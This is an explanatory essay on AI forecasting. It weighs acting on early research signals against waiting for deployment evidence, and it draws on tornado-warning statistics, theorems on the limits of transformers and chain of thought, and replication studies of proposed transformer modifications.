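# Acting on Theory or Waiting for Deployment Evidence in AI Forecasting

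## The choice between early and late evidence

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do and when. Governments, companies and research funders use these forecasts to decide what to test, regulate or fund. Forecasters get much of their evidence from research papers, which describe new ways of building and training AI systems before anyone sells a product based on them. Most of these ideas never get beyond the paper, but some end up in systems that hundreds of millions of people use.

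Suppose a forecaster has estimated that AI systems will be able to do a certain month-long programming job by the end of 2028. Researchers then publish a method that they say can train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the same quality with half the computation. They have tested it only on small models. If they are right, AI may be able to do the job sooner. The forecaster could move her date earlier now, or wait until other groups have repeated the result or a company has released a model that uses the method and people can see what it does. Moving the date now risks announcing a change that never happens, but by the time she has better evidence, it may be too late for people to prepare.

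### Reading the claim

In this field, a *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets the parameters. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model would have given the true continuation a higher probability. *Training loss* measures how bad the predictions are. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that gives the right fragment a probability of one half scores 0.69 on it, and one that gives it a tenth scores 2.30, so lower is better. Most current language models are *transformers*, a design Google researchers published in 2017. For each fragment, a transformer calculates how much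 to draw on each of the fragments around it.

*Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Korinek (2024) explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that the number of parameters and the amount of training data together determine how much compute a model needs. A common rule of thumb for transformers is to multiply the two together and then by six, so a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion fragments of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. However, Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that people count operations at different levels of numerical precision. Some also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two, a difference as large as the saving in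 the forecaster's paper.

The paper will probably also report scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for marking the answers. Unlike loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, a benchmark score measures how well the model does the tasks someone chose to include.

### Method, capability and use

Discussions of AI progress often confuse new methods, capability changes and practical use. A paper describes a new method. Forecasters want to know about a *capability change*, which is a change in what AI systems can do, or in the cost of doing it, that is large enough to alter a forecast or a decision. Practical use begins when people rely on the systems for their work.

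In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, and argue that each runs on its own timescale. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention, a code editor built on them as a product, and individuals who make simple apps with AI as early adopters. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, use slightly different stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They ask when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then when widely used products include it, and then when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security.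 They note that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 may both be correct, because they are predicting different events.

The gaps between these events vary widely. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains in American factories came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity, and they compare this with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But fast sign-ups are limited evidence of effective use. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reviews earlier research on general-purpose technologies, which found that firms that adopt a technology still need to experiment, invest further and reorganise before they use it well.

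Even a method that works as described may not amount to a capability change, because AI developers regularly find ways to save computation. Korinek cites estimates, now two years old, that the computation used for leading models doubled every six months and that algorithms became about 2.5 times more efficient each year. At those rates, halving the computation needed is equivalent to six months of growth in computing, or about nine months of ordinary progress in algorithms. A forecaster who extrapolates both trends has already assumed that such savings will continue. The paper is a reason to change her forecast date only if the saving is larger than usual or comes in addition to the others.

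### The stages of evidence

Evidence about a method tends to build up in a certain order. It may start with a *theoretical result*, which is a proof, a formal analysis or a first-principles argument about what the method can or cannot do. Korinek relies on such a result when he discusses how far AI might go. Neural networks, which include transformers, can in theory approximate any function to any desired accuracy, given sufficient resources and data. The theorem rules out one possible limit on what AI can do, but it doesn't show how much data and computation a particular task would take, which a forecaster also needs to know to set a date.

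The next evidence comes from a small experiment in which the authors train a few models with the new method and a few without it, then compare loss or benchmark scores. A good result shows that the method worked for people who wanted it to work and who chose the settings. In an independent test, another team chooses the settings, writes its own code and perhaps uses other data, but the models are usually about the same size as in the first experiment.

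Researchers test whether a method's advantage holds, grows or disappears at larger scale by training a series of increasingly large models. The billion-parameter model above took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and the systems whose abilities the forecaster wants to predict may take a hundred thousand times as much.

When a company uses the method in a released model, it has risked its own training budget on the idea. Outsiders can see what the whole system does, but they may still learn little about the method itself, since a new model usually combines many changes and the company need not list them. The last evidence to arrive is measured effects in use: hours saved, errors made, jobs handed over, accidents. These can contradict all the earlier evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-software company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's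 internal validation and then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool could draw on doctors' own judgment that a patient had sepsis.

The order is not strict. Many methods never have a theorem proved about them, and a company can go straight from a private experiment to a release. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs that the industry is sharing less of its research. If so, some of the early evidence exists but forecasters cannot read it.

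People who argue about whether "theory" predicts AI progress are often talking about different stages of research. In the narrow sense, theory means proofs and formal analysis. In the loose sense, it means all research before deployment, including experiments that trained real models on real data. Even if theorems have been poor guides, experiments may still be useful. Here, *theoretical result* refers to theory in the narrow sense, and *research signal* means any evidence available before a released model uses the method, including theoretical results, small experiments, replications, and tests at larger scale. *Deployment evidence* comes from systems in practical use and includes released models, usage, measured effects on work, and incidents. Korinek's list of things to watch includes both research signals, such as research breakthroughs, and deployment evidence, such as product releases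 and adoption across the economy. He also lists financial markets, whose prices reflect how investors interpret the other evidence.

### Two ways to be wrong

Weather forecasters have long scored their warnings. Sergeant J. P. Finley used a two-by-two table to score tornado forecasts, and *NWS Tornado Warnings*, by Kennedy, Brooks and Correia, lists the measures that forecasters still calculate from it. The same table works for forecasts about AI.

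| | The capability change came in the stated period | It did not come |
|---|---|---|
| **The forecaster warned** | Correct early warning | False early warning |
| **The forecaster did not warn** | Late recognition | Correct silence |

A *false early warning* is a forecast, based on a research signal, of a capability change that does not happen within the period the forecaster stated. A forecast with no stated period could not be proved wrong. *Late recognition* means noticing a capability change after the time when a response would have been most useful. *Lead time* is the interval between a signal and the change it points to.

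Careless scoring can make late recognition look like success. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) examined 31 years of American tornado warnings. They found that, until October 2007, the official statistics counted a tornado as warned even if the warning came after it had formed, as long as it was still going. They imagine a system that detects every tornado just after it forms, which would have a perfect detection rate but never give advance warning. A forecaster who announces AI capability changes based on products already on sale could likewise have a perfect detection rate without predicting any of the changes.

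Average lead time can also be misleading. The weather service used to record a lead time of zero for every tornado it had not warned of in advance, so the average could rise because warnings came earlier or because more tornadoes had one. Brooks and Correia separated the two and found that from 1986 to 2011 the share of tornadoes with an advance warning rose from about a quarter to 70 percent, while the average lead time of those warnings stayed near 19 minutes. They also cite research in which lead times of up to 15 minutes were associated with fewer deaths, but longer ones brought little or no further benefit.

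### Moving the threshold

A forecaster who must either warn or keep quiet has some threshold for how strong the evidence must be before she warns, even if she has never written it down. Brooks and Correia describe this with two overlapping bell curves. One shows how strong the evidence looks in cases where the event later happens, and the other shows how strong it looks in cases where it does not. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, measures how well the evidence distinguishes the two kinds of case.

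In an invented example, 10 of 100 new methods will lead to a capability change, and the peaks are one standard deviation apart, so the evidence is weak. With a threshold halfway between the peaks, the forecaster catches most of the real changes but also issues many false warnings. She then raises the threshold by one standard deviation. Finally, she keeps the higher threshold but gets better evidence, with the peaks two standard deviations apart.

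| | Changes caught | Changes missed | False early warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence, low threshold | 7 | 3 | 28 |
| Weak evidence, high threshold | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Better evidence, high threshold | 7 | 3 | 6 |

The higher threshold removed 22 false warnings but made her miss four more real changes. Only the better evidence kept both false warnings and misses low. The low threshold in the top row could still be the sensible choice if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, even though four in five of its warnings were wrong.

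The tornado record shows both a change in the warning threshold and an improvement in the evidence. After the disasters of spring 2011, above all the tornado at Joplin, Missouri, there were calls for fewer false alarms. False alarms fell from 2012, but the share of tornadoes warned of in advance also dropped, to about half in 2013–2016, and average lead time fell to under 16 minutes. Brooks and Correia conclude that the National Weather Service's skill had stayed roughly constant and its threshold for issuing warnings had risen. They infer this from the statistics, since the change in threshold was not an announced policy. An inspector general later found that the service had missed its goals for detection and lead time since 2011, according to E&E News' *NWS failing to meet tornado warning standards, IG finds*. In the early 1990s, by contrast, the evidence had improved, most likely because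 of a new radar system, and forecasters became better at telling tornadoes from false alarms.

Radar improved the evidence without making anyone wait for it. An AI forecaster usually has to wait for better evidence, such as the results of an independent test or a larger training run, and each stage she waits for reduces her lead time. She can avoid losing that time only if someone runs the test sooner.

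### The case for each policy

The case for acting on research signals is that safeguards, tests and laws take time to prepare. Sarma and colleagues also observe that a dangerous capability can be consequential before it is widely used, so a forecaster who waits for usage figures may recognize the danger only after harm has occurred. A good record of predicting "no change" doesn't prove much either. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening in any year. It happens once in 50 years on average, and until it does, a person who says "about zero" every year scores better than one who says 2 percent. Distinguished people have made that mistake about technology. Korinek recalls that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing nuclear power as "moonshine". Acting on an early signal can also be cheap, since the first response to a striking paper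 may just be paying somebody to repeat the experiment.

The first reason to wait is that there are many early signals and most of them lead to little. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, with no clear sign that progress has kept pace, and that the transformer has stayed dominant for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. They also do not treat good test scores as decisive, since GPT-4's reported place in the top tenth on the bar exam is weak evidence of whether it can practise law. In their view, both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, which is slow because people and institutions change slowly, so those who wait for deployment evidence will still have time to respond. Acting early can also do harm, because false alarms waste money and reduce trust in whoever issues them. *International AI Safety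 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of the problem the "evidence dilemma" and warns that governments which move too soon can entrench measures that do not work.

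## What theorems and first-principles arguments can predict

A theoretical result can come decades before anyone builds a useful system that it describes, but it doesn't give a date for that system. Theorists have proved that neural networks can compute almost anything, and also that some networks cannot do very simple things. Readers have mistaken both kinds of proof for forecasts. How much a proof should change a forecast depends on what the proof assumes and whether the systems people later build satisfy those assumptions.

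### A network for every function

The theorem behind Korinek's remark that neural networks can approximate any function dates from 1989. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one *hidden layer*, a row of units between the input and the output. The input *x* is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each unit multiplies them by its own weights, adds a constant and passes the total through a *sigmoidal* function σ, which approaches 0 for very negative totals and 1 for very positive ones. The output of the network is a weighted sum over its *k* units:

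G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + αₖσ(yₖ·x + θₖ)

Cybenko proved that for any continuous function *f* of these inputs and any margin of error greater than zero, some network of this form stays within that margin of *f* on every input. He placed no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for a wider class of functions that includes virtually all those used in applications. They concluded that when such a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units, or an output that the inputs do not fully determine. Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", or units. He also pointed out that sums of sine and cosine waves have the same approximating power. Mathematicians had known this long before,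 but they did not conclude from it that sums of waves would eventually perform tasks such as writing computer programs.

A theorem may fail to lead to a capability change for any of four reasons. The kind of model people build may have no solution to the task, training may not find a solution that exists, finding one may take more parameters, data or computation than anyone will use, or the task may not matter for anyone's work. The universal approximation theorem addresses only the first, by showing that a solution exists for networks of unlimited size. It held for both the weak networks of 1989 and the far more capable ones that followed, so forecasters could not have used it to predict when the change would come.

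### The missing layer

Twenty years before Cybenko, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* (1969), which contains the best-known proof of what a neural network cannot do. The simplest perceptron has no hidden layer. Its inputs feed a single output unit, which gives 1 if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This unit cannot compute *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

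To see why, call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* cannot be negative. When only the first input is 1, the output must be 1, so *a* must exceed *t*. Likewise, *b* must exceed *t*. Then *a* + *b* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is not negative. But when both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, which requires *a* + *b* to be no more than *t*. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions, so more training would not help.

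One hidden layer removes the difficulty. One hidden unit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 when both are, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. The same method computes *parity*, whether the number of 1s in a list is odd. For a list of 20 inputs, the network uses 20 hidden units, the first responding to at least one 1, the second to at least two, and so on, and alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. Hornik and colleagues proved that a single hidden layer can reproduce any function on a finite set of inputs exactly, with one hidden unit for each possible input. That general method needs over a million units for lists of 20, so parity requires unusually few.

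Minsky and Papert had left open the possibility that networks with more layers would do better. According to Hornik and colleagues, researchers began to explore it only in the last few years before 1989. A forecaster in 1970 who took the proof as a limit on neural networks in general would have been badly wrong, although the proof was correct. She could have seen at once that the proof didn't cover networks with an extra layer, but predicting when anyone would be able to train that layer was much harder. Cybenko noted that even in 1989 people seldom used units with hard thresholds, because they lacked good algorithms to train them.

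### Following a coin

The corresponding limit on transformers concerns how many layers they have. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, illustrate it with an example in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, and only Carl's is gold. Alice trades with Carl, then Alice with Emma, then Bob with Dan, then Emma with Bob. The gold coin goes from Carl to Alice, then to Emma, then to Bob. If the first two trades happen in the opposite order, Alice ends up with it. Keeping track of the coin is an example of what computer scientists call *state tracking*, as is following chess moves, a long story or the variables in a program.

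A light switch is easier to follow because only the number of flips matters, and a machine can count them all at once. The order of the coin trades matters, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to track them. A model with 30 layers does 30 rounds of parallel work, however many trades it reads.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, including gates that count, and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Tracking five coins is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, whose circuits may slowly get deeper as the input gets longer. Most experts believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, no such transformer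 of fixed depth can track five coins through trading sequences of every length. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, as they do in real models. The limit does not apply to four coins, which can be tracked with a shortcut of fixed depth.

The qualification "every length" matters because a machine could combine neighbouring trades in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, handling 1,000 trades in ten rounds. The theorem therefore allows a deep enough model to be right at any length its users care about, provided training finds such a method.

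### Writing the steps down

A model that writes down who has the gold coin after each trade only has to work out one trade at a time. Researchers call this intermediate text a *chain of thought*. The model reads back each word it has written, so every word gives it another pass through all its layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzed what a transformer gains as the number of written steps grows with the input length *n*.

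| Steps the model writes | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best; only problems that need very little memory |
| In proportion to *n* | Adds state tracking for any system with a fixed number of states |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

The gains in the last two rows require a somewhat idealised transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that taking as many steps as in the last row is probably impractical with a large model. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) expresses the gain from written steps in terms of circuit size, proving that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* steps can solve anything a circuit of *T* gates can.

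Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved two theorems about transformers evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo a prime. The first assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Under that assumption, for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows polynomially with the expression's length, there is some length at which no such transformer can evaluate every expression directly. The second theorem shows that a five-layer transformer can evaluate them by writing out the working, even if its width does not grow with the expression's length. In their experiments, models that answered directly mostly scored below 60 percent on this and similar tasks, while models trained on worked solutions learned them.

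Other researchers had already found chains of thought by experiment in 2021 and 2022, so these theorems did not predict them. The theorems did show which tasks ought to benefit, about a year before companies began releasing *reasoning models*, which they train to write long chains before answering. Someone who had read only the first theorem of each pair might have forecast that transformers would never keep track of a long series of events. But that theorem assumes the model answers at once, and developers kept the transformer while letting it write a chain of thought first.

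Training has not reliably found the solutions that theory shows to exist. Feng and colleagues' construction works for expressions of any length, but *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) points out that their trained models generalized from 15 numbers in an expression to only 18. Larger models have got much further, but their results vary widely. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ten models on five documents, each with 1,000 events in which things swapped rooms. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five models solved at most one.

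### Checking the predictions

Theory is most useful to a forecaster when it contradicts what people expect of a new method. *State-space models* such as Mamba, a rival to the transformer, carry a running summary of the text from word to word. Many researchers expected this to make them good at state tracking, and an earlier proof seemed to support that view. Merrill and colleagues showed that the proof assumed an unlimited number of layers. With a fixed number, Mamba and its relatives fall within the complexity class TC⁰, as transformers do. In their experiments, both kinds of model failed to learn to combine long series of rearrangements, while a single layer of an older recurrent design succeeded. A forecaster who read the proof could have discounted the claim that Mamba was better at state tracking without waiting to see how products built on it performed.

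He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, went further and made a numerical prediction. They took the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and asked models for the combined effect of a series of them. They showed that on this task, a model that can't use the content of its chain of thought can do no better than guessing once the series is long enough, so it should be right one time in 60, or 1.67 percent. Small transformers trained to write each intermediate result were right every time, for series of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent.

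They also trained models to answer without a chain of thought. A two-layer model kept track of about the first 8 rearrangements, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. The theorem implied that each depth would have some limit, but only the experiment could show where it was, and a forecast may depend on whether that limit is 30 steps or 30,000.

Two other results come more from training than from any theoretical limit. On a different set of 60 operations, which a fixed-depth circuit can combine perfectly, the models without a chain reached only 25 percent on long series. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting, which narrowed it to four possibilities, and guessed among those. Models that wrote down only some of the intermediate results also scored no better than chance, although four layers can handle about 30 rearrangements in one pass when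 the training data include the result at every step.

Results for released models were less clear-cut. He and colleagues gave the problem in words to Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model. With its chain of thought, it was right 62 percent of the time on series of four, 29 percent on series of eight, and at most 7.5 percent on longer ones. Without the chain, no Qwen3 model exceeded 3 percent at any length. On competition mathematics from the 2024 AIME, removing the chain lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 percentage points. He and colleagues count the AIME result as confirmation too, but it is weaker evidence. Nobody knows how well the best possible model could do on those problems without writing anything, so the theory predicts no particular score, and a model trained to rely on its chain might do badly without it for other reasons.

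The theorems also apply to newer, unproven methods. Some developers are trying to compress reasoning into a few hidden steps. Others build language models that refine a whole passage in a fixed number of rounds, and in September 2026 TypeSafe AI announced Jev, a model that answers in one pass. On long enough rearrangement problems, all of these should do no better than guessing, however they are trained, and anyone with access to the models can test this. Jev's intended uses, such as sorting requests and extracting information, probably don't need long chains of dependent steps, so this limit shouldn't affect them.

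### Parity again

People can also drop a limit's assumptions when they repeat it. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers with *hard attention* cannot compute parity. With hard attention, each part of the model that looks back over the text reads only the position with the highest score. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites this proof to claim that transformers cannot compute parity "regardless of scale".

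Real transformers take weighted averages over many positions, so they can count. Parity also lies inside TC⁰, as Merrill and colleagues note in their light switch example, so the general limit on immediate answers does not exclude it. But Hahn extended his result to ordinary attention, assuming that the model's internal functions are smooth. Changing one of 1,000 inputs reverses the parity but moves an average by at most a thousandth, so a smooth function that computes parity from the average has to be extremely sensitive.

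That makes parity hard to learn for long inputs, but it doesn't prove that learning it is impossible at any scale. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained could add up 128 numbers modulo 60 without writing out any steps. Since 60 is even, the answer has the same parity as the sum. The 1969 and 2020 proofs are both correct, and the forecasts based on them went wrong when someone left out which kind of network each proof covered.

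### What extra power is worth

Even a real limit may not stop a model from being useful. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) offers one reason why transformers do so well despite their limits: many situations can be split into parts that a model can track separately. If a story follows two people around a town, a model can update each person's location without tracking every combination of locations. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues looked for the limit in a more realistic setting, program traces that occasionally print the values of variables. They report that transformers still failed, while certain recurrent models succeeded. But when the models could see only some of the program's actions, those recurrent models could do worse than an older type of recurrent model.

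*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the largest test so far of whether the theory leads to gains in an ordinary language model. The researchers replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent ones. They proved that the mixture can solve formal problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, with 49 percent less training, which is close to the halving claimed in the forecaster's paper. The hybrid needed only 35 percent less training to reach the same training loss, so the size of the reduction depends on the measure.

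The gains did not appear where the theory suggested they would. At the end of the main training run, the hybrid scored 2.5 points lower than the original on code, and after a further stage it scored less than a point higher. On a programming benchmark that the original's developers had not used during development, it still scored slightly lower. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that being able to solve certain formal problems does not obviously help with exam questions, and they offer a further mathematical argument for why it might. The success of hybrids could also have other explanations. Several companies have released hybrids without the small change to the recurrent layers that state tracking requires, and hybrids use less memory. In the Olmo design, a recurrent layer needs about a fifteenth of the memory of the attention layer it replaces. The experiment is good evidence for hybrids,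 but weaker evidence that the theorem explains their success.

### Arguing from the brain

First-principles forecasts use physical quantities rather than theorems to estimate how hard a task is. These quantities include how much computation the brain uses and how much data a person sees. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues for this approach over the more common one of extrapolating from what AI can do now.

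Erdil's case rests partly on past predictions. In a 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well at tasks whose steps a programmer could write out, but within a decade language models were doing tasks whose steps nobody could write out. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the AI researcher Andrew Ng did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts from the roughly 20 percent of work that language models could affect, keeps the 23 percent of it that would be worth automating, and applies a cost saving of about 15 percent. Erdil accepts the result as a reasonable estimate for better versions of current models, but it leaves out everything that later systems might do and current ones cannot.

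For such tasks, Erdil starts from the brain, which shows that a solution exists. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough training. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023. Developers also have enough computing power to run such a system and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil argues that finding one should take far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, because physics limits how much useful computation evolution could have done.

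He then estimates that between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations have been used so far, and assumes that the total needed is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten from that starting point up to 10⁴⁵. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, starting from 10³⁰, it will cover three of the 15 factors of ten, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20 percent. He halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model. He adds that the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be well above 10 percent, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

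That answer depends mostly on the chosen range. If the upper end were 10⁴⁰, the same calculation would give 30 percent. If the starting point were 10²⁶, it would give 16 percent, and a sceptic who thought the search would take at least 10³⁵ operations would get zero. The brain is evidence that a solution exists and can run on a feasible amount of computation, but the 20 percent is an estimate of how soon people will find it, and the argument has almost no evidence about that. Erdil's history is also one-sided, since he lists failed extrapolations without counting failed first-principles forecasts. His main example of a first-principles forecast is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, a date that has not yet arrived.

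He also expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people especially efficient methods, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the range. AI would then match people at scientific reasoning before it matched them at seeing and moving about, although an influential 2023 study had treated a need for scientific skills as a reason to expect a job to be hard to automate. Forecasters can test this predicted order one task at a time, without waiting for human-level AI.

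### When to move the date

Erdil concedes that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some extent. The forecaster's month-long programming job is probably one of them, since language models already write programs, so she has little reason to change her date because of his brain estimate.

The limits on transformers give her little reason either. Long programming jobs do involve keeping track of changing variables, but a model can write down as many steps as it needs. The theory is more relevant to what the job will cost, because each written step takes another pass through the model. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* describes how a model that tracks small details this way can waste computation and fill up the text it can read at once. If the forecaster had assumed that prices would collapse because models would soon reason without writing anything,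 the work of He and colleagues is a good reason to drop that assumption now, without waiting for anyone to release such a model.

She should give much less weight to a proof that a new design *can* represent more than the old one. Researchers can often prove this about designs that never become useful, so she would expect to see such a proof whether or not the method was going to matter. If the paper that promises to halve training computation includes one, she should keep her date unchanged until someone else has measured the saving.

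## How often published improvements survive independent tests

Researchers who propose a change to the transformer usually report that it beats the standard design. Two studies, five years apart, tested many of these claims. In each, one team rebuilt the published changes in its own code, trained the resulting models under the same conditions and compared them with an unmodified model. Most of the reported gains failed to *transfer*, that is, to reappear in another team's code, at another scale or on other tasks.

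### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but the most widely used language models included few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 of the proposed changes in a single Google codebase. Their standard model had 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and, with a few exceptions, held either parameter count or computation roughly constant. They measured loss on unseen text, then trained the models further and scored them on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained separate models to translate.

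Their results table lists 51 variants, counting different versions of the same idea separately. Only 15 ended with a lower loss than the standard model, and that count is generous because each variant had only one full-length run and two runs of an identical model differ a little by chance. They also ran every variant five times for the first eighth of training. At that point, only 8 variants beat the standard model's average by more than two standard deviations of its five runs.

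Three of the eight had two to five times as many parameters. One of the three was a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its parameters for each fragment of text and so needs little extra computation. The other five were small changes. Four were *gated units*, in which a layer multiplies one set of numbers by another, and the fifth was RMS normalization, a simpler way of rescaling the numbers passing through the model.

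To check whether their own mistakes could explain so many failures, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 of the methods. All six who replied confirmed that the new code was correct. The team also tried to improve one method, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 configurations. Its early loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. They concluded that many gains probably depend on the code and tasks the inventors used. Several of the successful methods had originated in the codebase used for the tests.

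The methods that passed did well afterwards. SwiGLU, the gated unit with the lowest loss, and RMS normalization are part of the unmodified model in the second study. DeepSeek-V3, a large 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture of experts. A forecaster who in 2021 had considered only the 8 clear successes would have ignored most of the false leads and kept some of the changes that mattered.

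### The 2026 update

In May 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with larger models and mostly newer changes, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. Their unmodified model has 1.2 billion parameters and resembles Meta's Llama 2. They trained it and each modified version on the same 23 billion fragments of text, with the same settings and nearly identical amounts of computation. They averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks, including common-sense questions, reading comprehension and school exams.

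Zhao and colleagues trained the unmodified model three times to find out how much scores vary by chance. Each run used a different *seed*, a number that determines the random choices in training. The model scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. A gain no larger than this variation, called the *noise floor*, could be luck. They called a modification better or worse if its score was more than two standard deviations from the three-run average.

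They describe their sample as 20 modifications, but one of the 20 is the unmodified model, so they tested 19.

| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Modifications | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 6 | +0.4 to +0.9 points |
| Within the noise | 7 | −0.2 to +0.3 points |
| Worse | 6 | −0.5 to −16.1 points |

Scores on single benchmarks are much noisier than the average across benchmarks. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the unmodified model on a different make of chip, its average score changed by only 0.01 points, but its score rose by 2.9 points on one benchmark and fell by 2.1 on another. A three-point gain on one benchmark, from one run, may therefore be noise.

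### Nineteen chances to be lucky

Scientists often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Such a test gives a false positive for an average of 1 in 20 modifications that have no effect. If none of the 19 modifications had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 percent. The tests here were not fully independent, since they all used the same baseline average. If the baseline runs happened to score low, every modification would look better than it was.

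The *Bonferroni correction* addresses this by dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests. A gain then passes only if chance would produce one that large at most about once in 380 tries. Two of the six gains passed, those from Softpick and HybridNorm. Softpick changes how a transformer spreads its attention over the text. In the version that Zhao and colleagues built, the model ignores every fragment that would get less than an equal share. HybridNorm changes where in each layer the model rescales its numbers.

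The remaining four gains may still be real. If no modification had any effect, 19 tests would produce about 0.5 false gains on average, but Zhao and colleagues found six gains. The correction makes false positives rare but also makes it more likely that real effects are missed.

Softpick's success is less certain than its corrected result suggests, because the calculation treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as if it were exact. Zhao and colleagues also ran Softpick three times, and compared the two sets of runs with a test that allows for this uncertainty. The test gave a p-value of 0.0053. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 19, giving 0.10, so Softpick does not pass on this test. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the repeated runs changed the order of the training data. If they did not, the true noise may be larger. Still, all three Softpick runs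 scored higher than all three runs of the unmodified model, and one of the two Softpick repeats scored slightly lower than the first run while the other scored slightly higher. The gain is probably real, but it is less than one point.

### At three billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained the unmodified model and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. Three of the modified models *diverged*, meaning that their training became unstable and failed. One of them, HybridNorm, diverged with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Softpick was therefore the only modification that both passed the correction and trained stably at the larger size.

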